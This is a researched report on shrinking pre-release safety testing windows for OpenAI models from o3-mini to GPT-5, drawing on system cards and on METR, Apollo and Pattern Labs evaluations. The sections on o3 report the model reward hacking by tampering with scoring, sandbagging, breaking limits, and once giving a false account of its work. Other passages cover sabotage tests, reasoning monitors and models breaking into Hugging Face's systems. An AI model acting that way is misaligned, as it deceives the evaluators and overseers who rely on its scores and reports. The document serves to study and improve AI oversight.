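### o3-mini and GPT-4.5, early 2025

OpenAI's next major system card was clearer about which model versions had been tested. It covered o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model released on 31 January 2025. OpenAI (2025) stated that red teamers and two human persuasion studies had used a near-final checkpoint, and that all other results came from the final model. It judged that small later improvements did not change the risk ratings. These disclosures addressed the main complaint in the o1 dispute, though OpenAI did not present them as a response to it.

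OpenAI also let outsiders attack o3-mini before the launch. On 4 January, 27 days ahead, it put the near-final checkpoint in an online arena where people compete to get forbidden answers out of AI models. An average of 3.6% of users' attacks succeeded, compared with 4.0% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for o1. Nearly four weeks is a respectable amount of time for this kind of testing, but the arena covered subjects such as extremism and self-harm rather than the kind of long tasks METR studies. That omission matters because o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to reach medium risk for autonomy.

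GPT-4.5 followed on 27 February. It was OpenAI's largest model so far, but it did not reason at length before answering, and it did worse than o1 on most of the Preparedness tests. METR had an earlier checkpoint for seven days, as long as it had spent with o1-preview. OpenAI (2025) wrote that METR ran "quick experiments" with a scaffold it had optimised for o1. METR estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person around 30 minutes.

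Judging by o1-preview, testing a model for a single week with a borrowed scaffold seems likely to underestimate it. For GPT-4.5, METR also had some of OpenAI's internal results, which OpenAI helped it interpret. Those results placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1, as did METR's experiments. METR thought this approach was promising, and checking a developer's work can be quicker than repeating it. But the developer has to share the relevant results, and OpenAI shared only a subset.

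METR also warned that outsiders who test a fully trained model can give only "limited safety assurances". It could not rule out that GPT-4.5 was sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) or that better elicitation would reveal more ability. More days at the end of training would help with elicitation. For stronger assurance against sandbagging, METR suggested dedicated tests and access to models during development, which a longer final window would not provide.

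OpenAI ran no new human red teaming on GPT-4.5 and reused two sets of difficult prompts that red teamers had produced for o3-mini and for deep research, a research tool built into ChatGPT. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers to 51% of the first set and 46% of the second, slightly better than GPT-4o on both. OpenAI argued these sets were still hard enough to reveal the current risks. Reusing prompts is a sensible way to save effort on a model with few new abilities, but old prompts can't reveal a weakness that only the new model has. The White House pledge did not clearly require more, since it covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier and OpenAI said GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model".

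METR also had a short window to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, quotes METR as saying that it did most of its reported work on the model in a single week.

### The time OpenAI gave its own staff

After GPT-4o, METR began testing OpenAI's models before release instead of after, but it got no more time with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 than with o1-preview in September 2024. It had a week with each. If Held's promise is read as covering outside evaluators, it was arguably half kept.

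It is harder to tell whether the Preparedness team got more time. For o1-preview and o3-mini, OpenAI wrote that it had run evaluations throughout development, "including a final sweep" before launch. It had used the same words about GPT-4o, whose final sweep very probably took the week that caused the complaints, so the wording doesn't show whether the later sweeps were longer.

OpenAI said it ran automated tests on GPT-4.5 throughout training and on early checkpoints, with a final round on the launched model. This avoids the problem with o1. A short final round may also be less of a worry than it was in May 2024, because automated tests don't require biologists to be available. But the Safety Advisory Group had lacked time to study any surprising result with GPT-4o, and OpenAI's description doesn't show that anyone had longer to do so with GPT-4.5.

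To check the promise, outsiders would need to know when the Preparedness team received each launch candidate, when the Safety Advisory Group received the results, and when leaders set the launch date. OpenAI has kept most of those dates private, so the published evidence from these releases can't confirm whether it gave its own staff more time after GPT-4o.

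## o3: what testers told the Financial Times in April 2025, and OpenAI's answer

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI launched o3, the Financial Times reported that the company's testers were getting less time than before. Its reporter Cristina Criddle had spoken to eight people familiar with the testing. The blogger Bernie Goldbach reproduced her article the next day in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025).

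### Four months between announcement and launch

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with record benchmark scores. A commentary in Lawfare, a law and national security website, noted at the time that outsiders did not yet know how well the model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. On 4 April 2025 OpenAI said it would release o3 in "a couple of weeks", and it released it on 16 April with a smaller model, o4-mini.

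A model called o3 existed for almost four months before the public could use it, which complicates the claim that testers had only days. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that the company ran automated tests throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, so its staff already had some results before the final week. But OpenAI did not explain how much o3 had changed since December, and results from the December version are useful only if the April version behaves in much the same way. Anyone who first received a near-final version in April had only days with it.

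The comparison with GPT-4 has a similar problem. GPT-4's six months ran from the end of its main training to its release. Counted from its announcement, o3 had about four months, and perhaps more. Comparing "six months" with "days" therefore exaggerates the change in OpenAI's own testing, because it sets the whole period after GPT-4's main training against only the last part of o3's. The comparison is fairer for outside testers. GPT-4's red teamers started work in the summer before its March release, whereas METR's tests of o3 took 15 days.

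### What the eight people described

Criddle's sources made several separate complaints, and OpenAI had an answer to each of them.

| Complaint | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Staff and outside groups had days for tests that used to take months, and some o3 testers had less than a week | It had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it |
| Testing had become less thorough, with too little time and too few resources for finding and reducing risks | It tested its models thoroughly and reduced their risks, especially the catastrophic ones |
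| Testers worked on checkpoints that OpenAI went on to change before release | The checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched |
| OpenAI had promised to test versions fine-tuned for misuse, but had done so only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model | Nobody had agreed on a recipe for such tests; its own methods were the best it could do, and its reports were open about them |

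One person testing o3 told the Financial Times that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less. The tester called the rush "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. He gave no figures for either, so outsiders could not check his claim.

A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If so, a week of testing could have missed them. This is one anonymous recollection, however, and Criddle does not identify the capabilities. The two months are also calendar time, and most of GPT-4's red teamers worked part-time, so they may have done only a few days of work in that period. A full-time team with good tools might have found the same capabilities sooner. Even so, there is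 a better-documented case of testers badly underestimating a model at the start. When METR tested o1-preview, it at first looked like a worse agent than GPT-4o.

### Pressure from competitors

The people Criddle spoke to blamed the rush on competition with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI. Other outlets, including Investing.com in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), added the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Investing.com article also reports that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. None of this proves why OpenAI chose its date for o3, but the competition explanation resembles the one Fortune's sources gave for GPT-4o, when the rival was Google.

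Zvi Mowshowitz, who had already criticised OpenAI for testing the wrong version of o1, thought the whole industry had overreacted to DeepSeek, which he considered months behind the leading companies. He believed OpenAI's early release decisions had been very good, and that the people now testing its models were capable but faced an impossible task. Testers need time to think, probe a model and build tools for it, and he did not believe anyone could do that in days.

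Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told Criddle that no regulation required companies to tell the public about "all the scary capabilities" of their models, and that companies would not hold back because they were under pressure to race. The EU's AI Act was due to require safety tests of the most powerful models starting later that year. On the day o3 came out, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, proposed a minimum testing period in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, arguing that safety should not put a company behind its rivals.

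OpenAI gave a more technical reason for moving faster in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its testing rules, published on 15 April. The company wrote that training models to reason could unlock new abilities with less training than before, so it could release better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. This plausibly explains why the tests had to be quicker, but not why the releases had to come as soon as the models were ready.

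The new framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. This provision applies to safeguards and does not authorize shorter tests.

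### What automation could replace

With its answer about efficiency, OpenAI conceded that testing now took less time. The disagreement was about whether anything had been lost.

OpenAI's system cards suggest that its testing had changed. OpenAI listed ten kinds of test for help with biological and chemical weapons for o3-mini in January 2025, but only four for o3 in April. Three of the January tests had human experts work with the model or its answers, and none of those three is on the April list. The four that remained are sets of questions, which software can put to a model very quickly.

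The expert tests were slow. In one, seven biologists spent a week working through long questions about biological threats with a version of o3-mini that had no safety training. All seven found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. In another, 46 biology experts made thousands of judgements comparing answers from several models with answers by human experts. Some of the o3 testers had less than a week for all of their testing.

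Human tests also need time afterwards to check for false alarms. Ten specialists in nuclear and radiological weapons held 123 conversations with the same unrestricted version of o3-mini, and at first rated eight of them high risk. Several other experts then reviewed those eight and lowered every rating to medium or low.

The shorter list matters more because one of its four tests, on the steps in creating a biological threat, was by OpenAI's account "reaching saturation", meaning that models now scored too well for the test to distinguish between them. OpenAI also judged that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would count as high risk.

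In OpenAI's defence, it may have run tests that it did not list, and it gave the American and British government institutes early access to o3 for their own work, including on biology. It had also made its hacking tests harder. A new test imitated the computer network of a small online retailer, and the model had to exploit several weak points to reach sensitive data. No OpenAI model managed this, even with hints. Tests like this suit automation, because software can run dozens of attempts and check whether the data got out.

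Automation therefore addresses the complaint about time for some of the work. It doesn't address the complaint about thoroughness in biology, where OpenAI's published tests had become narrower as the models approached the threshold. It also doesn't help an outside group such as METR, which has to adapt its own tools to each new model no matter how fast OpenAI's tests run.

OpenAI formalised this division of labour four days after Criddle's story. Under the second framework, every model it covers goes through automated "scalable evaluations". Slower "deep dives", such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies, may follow if the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, described the automated tests as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous but less frequent. OpenAI intends the deep dives to check that the automated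 tests are still reliable. If deep dives are too rare, an automated test could be unreliable for several releases before anyone noticed.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had also removed persuasion from its pre-release tests. Two of the persuasion tests for o3-mini had needed human participants, so the change removed another slow part of the process.

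### Whether the tested checkpoints matched the released models

A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that it was "bad practice" for a company to release a different model from the one it had tested. OpenAI replied that the versions were "basically identical", which is more plausible for some models than for others.

For o3-mini, OpenAI had used an earlier checkpoint only for red teaming and two persuasion studies, and it described the later changes as "small incremental post training improvements". OpenAI's o1-preview figures are harder to reconcile with its reply, because the success rate on professional hacking problems nearly tripled between the near-final version and the final one.

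OpenAI's answer is partly satisfactory for o3. The company ran a final round of automated tests on the versions it was considering for launch, so a late jump in hacking skill would probably have shown up. Its outside red teamers, who looked for weaknesses in how the model handled images, saw several checkpoints as they worked. OpenAI pooled their results, so readers cannot tell whether the last checkpoint was safer or less safe than the first.

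OpenAI's description of outside testers' access is also a little unclear. OpenAI wrote that they received both early checkpoints and the final candidates, but in the same document it wrote that METR had evaluated "earlier checkpoints". Both statements could be true if METR received the final version too late to use it.

The former employee's rule is too strict if it means that only tests of the final version count. A company that gives testers months with a model will almost always keep improving it during that time, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for checking models even earlier, because tests just before release cannot catch misbehavior during training or internal use. Early access and a check of the final version are both useful, and a short final check is enough only if it covers whatever may have changed. OpenAI had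 such a check for its automated tests, but for the red teaming, outsiders had to rely on its assurance that the tested and final versions were alike.

### The promise to test fine-tuned versions

OpenAI's answer on fine-tuning is the weakest of the four. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" with no safeguards in place. For example, to find out whether a model could help make a virus spread more easily, testers would collect specialist virology data, train the model on it and then test it. People familiar with this work told Criddle it was expensive because it required outside experts, custom data, engineers and computing power.

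OpenAI did run a weaker version of the testing it had promised. It trained "helpful-only" versions of o3, which don't refuse dangerous requests, and ran its biology and hacking tests on them. The promised fine-tuning would also have taught the model more about the dangerous subject, as a well-equipped person trying to misuse it might do.

The o3-mini system card illustrates what Criddle's sources meant. OpenAI tested several models as laboratory assistants on three tasks, including finding a published genome file and ordering DNA. The only model in the comparison that OpenAI labelled as fine-tuned was GPT-4o, by then eight months old. It succeeded 10% of the time on one task and failed the other two. Some versions of o3-mini, without any such fine-tuning, found the file more than 90% of the time. Fine-tuning an older model that still does worse than a new one doesn't show how well the new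 one would do if fine-tuned. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also noted that the card had no fine-tuned results for newer models.

OpenAI was right that the field had no agreed recipe. The position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that methods were not standardized across the leading companies. But Criddle's sources complained that OpenAI had not kept its own promise, and OpenAI had made that promise without waiting for a standard.

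OpenAI's claim to have been open about its methods is partly right. A careful reader of the o3-mini card could tell which model OpenAI had fine-tuned, but not why the newer ones were missing. OpenAI also wrote there that more prompting or fine-tuning was among the things "likely to elicit behaviors beyond what we observed", so it expected its published scores to understate what o3-mini could do.

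Adler had made the argument before Criddle's story, in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He praised OpenAI as the only company to have committed to task-specific tests, which he considered the strongest approach, but found little evidence that it was following through. He told Criddle that if OpenAI was not keeping the commitment, "the public deserves to know". A commenter on his post who signed as Daniel, apparently Kokotajlo, recalled warning colleagues in 2022 that dangerous-capability tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. He wrote that they had agreed and said they would get there eventually.

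Another reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep inventing better scaffolds. The reader argued that no pre-release test can therefore find a model's maximum capability, and fine-tuning would only bring the estimate closer. Someone replied in the comments that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test even those.

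The effect of fine-tuning matters most when a model is already near a threshold. GPT-4o was so weak at hacking that fine-tuning would probably not have changed its rating. By April 2025 that margin was shrinking. Given 12 attempts at each problem, o3 solved 59% of the professional hacking challenges, compared with 21% for o3-mini eleven weeks earlier. OpenAI already thought its models were close to the biology threshold, and in June Heidecke said he expected some of o3's successors to cross it (Fortune, 2025). Training o3 on virology might have pushed it over the threshold or shown that it would remain well below, but OpenAI published no result that would settle which.

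### What the second framework requires

The day before o3's launch, OpenAI replaced the promise. Under the second framework, tests should approximate everything that the kind of misuser OpenAI has in mind could get out of the model. Testers should use the model's most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that hardly ever refuses. The framework mentions fine-tuning only as an example of how to adjust the tests to a misuser's level of access: "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can retrain it.

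There is a reasonable case for the change. People who use o3 through ChatGPT cannot retrain it on virology data, so testing a retrained version would overstate the danger they pose. The framework also counts letting customers fine-tune a model as a significant change, which can require a new assessment.

But a thief who stole the weights could retrain the model too. The first framework based OpenAI's security on the riskiest version of the model it could produce, including by fine-tuning. Under the second, a model that becomes dangerous only after fine-tuning could stay below the high level, and so would not trigger the stricter security required at that level. Fine-tuning also gives testers a rough idea of what better prompts and scaffolds may bring out after release. OpenAI acknowledged that any single round of tests gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, but it set no margin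 to allow for further capabilities.

In the list of changes at the end of the document, OpenAI described the new wording as "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities. It did not mention that it had withdrawn a commitment, although Adler had called for that kind of openness in the Financial Times four days earlier. The wording may change, since Constantin (2026) reported that August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework again.

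o3 was the first model OpenAI released under the second framework. Its staff had done most of the testing while the first was still in force, but by the time the public could read the results, the promise to fine-tune for each kind of misuse no longer applied.

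## What o3's outside testers found, and what a short window can miss

Five outside organisations tested o3 before its launch on 16 April 2025. According to OpenAI's system card, published that day, METR studied how well the model works on its own, Apollo Research looked for deception, and the security company Pattern Labs tested its hacking skills. The American and British government institutes ran their own tests. METR is the only one of the five whose testing time OpenAI disclosed.

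### METR's 15 days

METR's work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini spanned 15 days, though The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* gives three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. Alternatively, METR may have had access for three weeks and spent 15 days of it testing. Either way, it had longer than the testers who told the Financial Times that they got less than a week.

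METR wrote in its report on the models that it had done the work in a "relatively short time". TechCrunch, a technology news site, corrected its article about this remark because METR had not meant that it had less time for o3 than for o1. OpenAI's published dates don't suggest a cut either. METR got about two weeks with the o1-preview series and one week with GPT-4.5. It had never had much longer with an OpenAI reasoning model than it had with o3.

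METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3. OpenAI said that outside testers also received the launch candidates, but it was describing the testers as a group, so METR may not have used them. The difference mattered little for METR's most striking result, that o3 cheated. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published that June, reported similar behaviour in the version OpenAI released.

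OpenAI shared some of its internal results with METR, as it had with GPT-4.5. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it free access to their models. An evaluator in that position can publish what it likes about its tests but can't make the company give it more time to run them.

### How capable o3 was, and how often it cheated

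METR's main measure was the time horizon. METR gives a model many software and research tasks and works out how long each would take a skilled person. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. This was about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and about 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. These are the times a skilled person would need, and the model may be much faster or slower.

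The horizon comes from a curve that METR fits to each model's results. In the notation of a later methods note by METR (2026), *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is then

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Suppose, for illustration, that *β* is 1 and *h* is 90 minutes. The model would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 22 minutes, but it would still complete about one in six tasks that take a person a full working day. A model with a 90-minute horizon can therefore sometimes complete much longer tasks, especially if a misuser can try the same thing many times.

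o3 did better than any public model METR had tested, and better than METR had projected from earlier trends. METR did not think the results showed a significant catastrophic risk.

o3 tried reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task) in roughly 1% of its attempts. On one task, where it was supposed to make a program run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by making the test record an implausibly short running time. METR counted successful hacks as failures when it calculated the horizon. If METR had missed them, it would have credited o3 with work the model hadn't done.

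Other published rates differ a little. The Decoder reported 1–2% of test cases. In its June post, METR gave 0.7% for HCAST, its large collection of software tasks, and wrote that reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a small set of hard AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30% there. The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If one run in 50 came from RE-Bench, it would be about 1.3%. On one RE-Bench task, METR eventually found reward hacking in every run. METR suggested that o3 reward hacked more often on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring program, though the tasks were also harder and used different scaffolds.

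The cheating raised the worry that o3 might also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on other tests. METR saw no sign of this in what o3 wrote, but it warned that sandbagging would not necessarily be visible there and that detecting it reliably would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. When METR tested GPT-5 that August, it concluded that sandbagging was unlikely, partly on the basis of an automated review of the model's reasoning (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025).

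### Apollo, Pattern Labs and the government institutes

Apollo tested whether o3 would deceive people to pursue a goal that Apollo had given it and strongly pushed it to follow. o3 schemed less often than o1 in these tests, but it sometimes broke a limit or a promise to get a task done, and in one case it later gave a false account of what it had done. In one type of test, it deliberately underperformed even when Apollo had given it no goal. Apollo thought o3 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, though it could cause smaller harms if nobody monitored it.

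In a separate set of tests, Apollo told the models to sabotage another AI model, to measure their skill at it rather than their inclination. o3 scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.17 for o4-mini and 0.05 for o3-mini. The jump from o3-mini to o3 is large for models released less than three months apart.

The sabotage results were also incomplete. Apollo had planned up to five attempts at each test and reported the best one. Because of "operational constraints", it gave some models fewer than five attempts, in some cases only one, and got no results for certain o3 tests. Fewer attempts tend to lower the best score. A model that succeeds one time in three has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance in a single attempt. Apollo therefore called its assessment a conservative lower bound. It did not explain the constraints. They may have been a lack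 of time, but faulty access or limits on how often testers could query the model would have had the same effect.

Pattern Labs gave o3 36 hacking challenges. It solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The company concluded that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. The model failed partly because it sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious one and abandoned its whole strategy, so a better scaffold might have raised its scores.

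The US AI Safety Institute tested o3's abilities in hacking and biology. Its British counterpart, by then called the AI Security Institute, covered those two areas along with chemistry and autonomy, and tested an early version of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI included no findings from either institute in the system card. The institutes had published a detailed joint report on o1, the previous model, four months earlier, so outsiders learned less from government testing of o3 than from government testing of o1.

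### Which tests need days, and which need only computers

A tester with enough computing power can run hundreds of automated attempts at once, and the whole batch takes about as long as the slowest one. But cost limits even this work. By July 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), sharply rising computing costs were putting financial pressure on the researchers who evaluate the leading models.

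Testers adapt a scaffold in rounds. They run the model, read how it failed, change the software and run it again, and each round needs the results of the one before. METR had needed several days of this with o1-preview, and o3 was also sensitive to its scaffold. When METR (2026) moved its tests to different software, o3's estimated horizon on the original tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78. The effect was modest, since the older and newer software gave almost the same result on a newer set of tasks, but METR found that o3 had done significantly better with the older software across the original tasks.

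Fine-tuning a model for a dangerous subject and running trials with human experts both depend on when specialists are free. More money can shorten some of this work, but rarely from months to days.

Some red teaming can be done faster by adding people. Red teamers spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous biological information from o3 and o4-mini, and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. Twenty-five people could do 1,000 hours of work in a week. OpenAI then simulated how a new monitoring system would have handled those conversations, and found that it would have blocked all but four. But the company acknowledged that this did not cover attackers who change their approach after being blocked. To test that, red teamers need to encounter the new defence, think of a way around it and try again. GPT-4's testers had months for this kind of back-and-forth.

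Analysis also takes longer than running the tests. To find cheating by o3, METR staff inspected RE-Bench runs with suspiciously high scores and had another AI model review the HCAST transcripts. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people had to check the flagged runs. Some cases were easy to judge because o3 described its plan openly, but others required knowledge of the task and a careful reading of the code. METR also had to decide what counted as reward hacking, and it chose to include some runs in which o3 looked for an answer file that didn't exist.

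The slowest job may be building tests that are hard enough. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without first developing more hard tasks. Longer access to a finished model could help, but an evaluator would do better to start building the tasks before the model exists.

### How rare a behaviour testers can expect to see

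The more attempts testers make, the rarer the behaviours they are likely to find. As an illustration, if every attempt is independent and has the same chance *p* of producing a behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| How often the behaviour occurs | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts | 30,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
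| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 95% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

METR could therefore expect to catch behaviour as common as o3's reward hacking in a fairly small set of tests, and it did. Testers with 300 attempts would almost always miss something that happens once in 10,000, but a million public uses would produce it about 100 times. A rare rude answer does little damage, but one successful attempt to sabotage a company's systems could do a lot.

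By the same arithmetic, testers can't rule out a behavior just because they never saw it. Apollo ran each of its scheming tests at least 100 times per model, and in one test neither o3 nor o4-mini ever pretended to share its developers' aims. If a behavior never appears in 100 attempts, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%.

Real attempts are not independent. In METR's data on o3, for example, the cheating was concentrated in a few tasks. Testers who left out RE-Bench would have seen much less of it, and they would still have underestimated it if they had run the other tasks ten times as often. For behaviour like this, a wider variety of tasks is more useful than extra attempts at the same ones, but new tasks take people time to write.

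Testers can also overlook behaviour that occurs during their tests. METR tried both of its detection methods, a score check and an AI reviewer, on one set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together they found five real cases of reward hacking, of which the score check missed two and the AI reviewer missed one. METR warned that its totals might be significant underestimates. If testers notice only two in three cases, their chance of catching a 1-in-100 behaviour in 300 attempts drops from 95% to about 87%. The loss is proportionally greater for rarer behaviour. An overworked team at the end of a two-week project will probably notice less than a rested one.

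### What METR learned about o3 after its release

OpenAI's system card gave the overall rate of cheating and one example. In a more detailed post in June, seven weeks after the launch, METR broke the rate down by type of task and examined whether o3 was cheating knowingly.

After o3 had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it consistently answered that its actions were what the user wanted, so METR could not treat every case as knowing misbehaviour. People doing METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. However, people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

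METR then tested whether telling o3 not to cheat would help. It took one task on which the model often cheated, added different instructions, and ran each version 20 times, counting how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces the results.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
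| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per row, the differences could easily be due to chance, but none of the instructions stopped the behaviour. METR cautioned that the Alzheimer's scenario was still somewhat contrived and o3 might act differently if the stakes appeared real.

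This experiment involved only 100 runs on a single task, so a team could have finished it within days, and probably faster. But METR first had to notice the cheating, check that it was real and think of the question to test. A longer window before release gives testers a chance to follow up on the first surprising result, and in METR's case that follow-up was the most informative part of the work.

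By June, METR had also got a limited look at o3's reasoning. METR wrote instructions for an AI classifier, and OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries, then shared the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 chosen at random. The flagged reasoning closely matched the plans that o3 had described in its answers, which was reassuring because it suggested that o3 was not hiding its cheating. OpenAI could have supplied this information before launch if the arrangement had existed then.

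Probably none of this would have changed the release. METR called the cheating it had seen relatively benign because it was easy to spot, and OpenAI launched o3 knowing that METR had found it. Reward hacking was not a category that could block a release under the Preparedness Framework. The later findings would have been more useful to customers deciding whether to trust o3 with unsupervised work. METR was more concerned about future models, since punishing obvious cheating in training may teach a model to cheat less obviously.

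METR's estimate of o3's abilities also changed. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its collection, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because it had found confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. o3's horizon rose from 94 minutes to 121, which is within the original margin of error of 48 to 165 minutes. In March, almost a year after o3's release, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Another two weeks of testing in April 2025 would probably not have produced either improvement.

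OpenAI was still adding to the system card in April 2026, when it published tests of whether other models could monitor o3's reasoning. It found that o3 could rarely control what appeared in its reasoning when instructed to, with a success rate approaching 1% for long chains of thought. That makes the reasoning more useful as evidence, because a model with so little control over it would struggle to hide a plan there. OpenAI based these tests on research from 2025 and 2026, so the original launch could not have included them in this form.

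METR guessed in June 2025 that the cheating was a general phenomenon rather than specific to o3, and later work supports that guess. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models in eight settings, some unrelated to coding, and found that every model exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring.

### Why METR thinks testing before release is not enough

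METR does not believe a longer window would solve the problem. It wrote of o3 that "pre-deployment capability testing is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself," as quoted by The Decoder. It had given its reasons in January 2025, before the argument about o3's schedule began.

METR argued that safety testing before sale suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger customers, but that a powerful AI model can do harm before it has any customers. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and it might pursue its own goals while the company uses it internally. Theft is a risk from the moment training ends, and it remains one even if the company withdraws the model from sale. METR still thought tests before release were likely to be necessary, but it wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training and to test for dangerous ones before their staff used it widely.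 It also asked for better security, more disclosure and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

METR's argument looked somewhat speculative at the time. Axios reported that in July 2026, during OpenAI's safety tests, the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Delaying a public launch could not have prevented that harm, because it occurred during the tests.

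METR's point about internal use is a reason to test earlier, but a weak reason to accept short testing windows before release. Many of the dangers OpenAI tests for, such as help with biological weapons, grow sharply when millions of people get access. Testing before release can catch those dangers, and METR's point doesn't make them less serious.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, METR instead examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start operating without permission on a small scale, but could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls repeated company-wide assessments much more promising, for risks from misaligned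 AI, than judging one model at its public release. Evaluators working this way would not depend on a launch date, but they would still depend on the companies for access.

Release-day tests have continued alongside this work and have not become easier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities that matter for automating AI research were getting harder to measure. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 10 business days of access, slightly less than the 15 days its work on o3 spanned.

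## How long testers got for OpenAI's later models, and proposals for a minimum period

OpenAI gave METR more time with GPT-5, its next flagship, than with o3. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release on 7 August, according to miclchen's list of testing windows. It had had a week with GPT-4.5 and 15 days with o3, so testing time did not decline steadily after o3. Later windows were shorter, however. In September 2026 Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, the first model to which OpenAI gave its highest cybersecurity risk rating, critical.

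### GPT-5: four weeks and a view of the model's reasoning

METR worked on GPT-5 for three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI then had six days to act on them before the launch, whereas it had released o1-preview three days after METR finished its work on that model.

METR saw none of o3's private reasoning before that model's launch, but with GPT-5 it could have an AI model review GPT-5's reasoning during METR's tests. It wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that this had exposed many cases of cheating and helped settle whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming.

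The other addition was an "assurance checklist", a set of questions to OpenAI about things METR could not test for itself. According to METR's report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. The last answer addresses a problem METR had with o1, when it did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. A direct answer to such a question can save days of trial and error. However, METR did not verify the answers and assumed they were true.

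Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as saying the access had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models". She also gave some of the credit to better testing methods.

With this information, METR could also assess the risks of models beyond GPT-5. It judged that another advance as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5 was unlikely to let models automate AI research or survive on their own outside human control. Assessing future models in this way partly addresses METR's complaint that tests just before release come too late.

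### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: two weeks, interrupted by a bug

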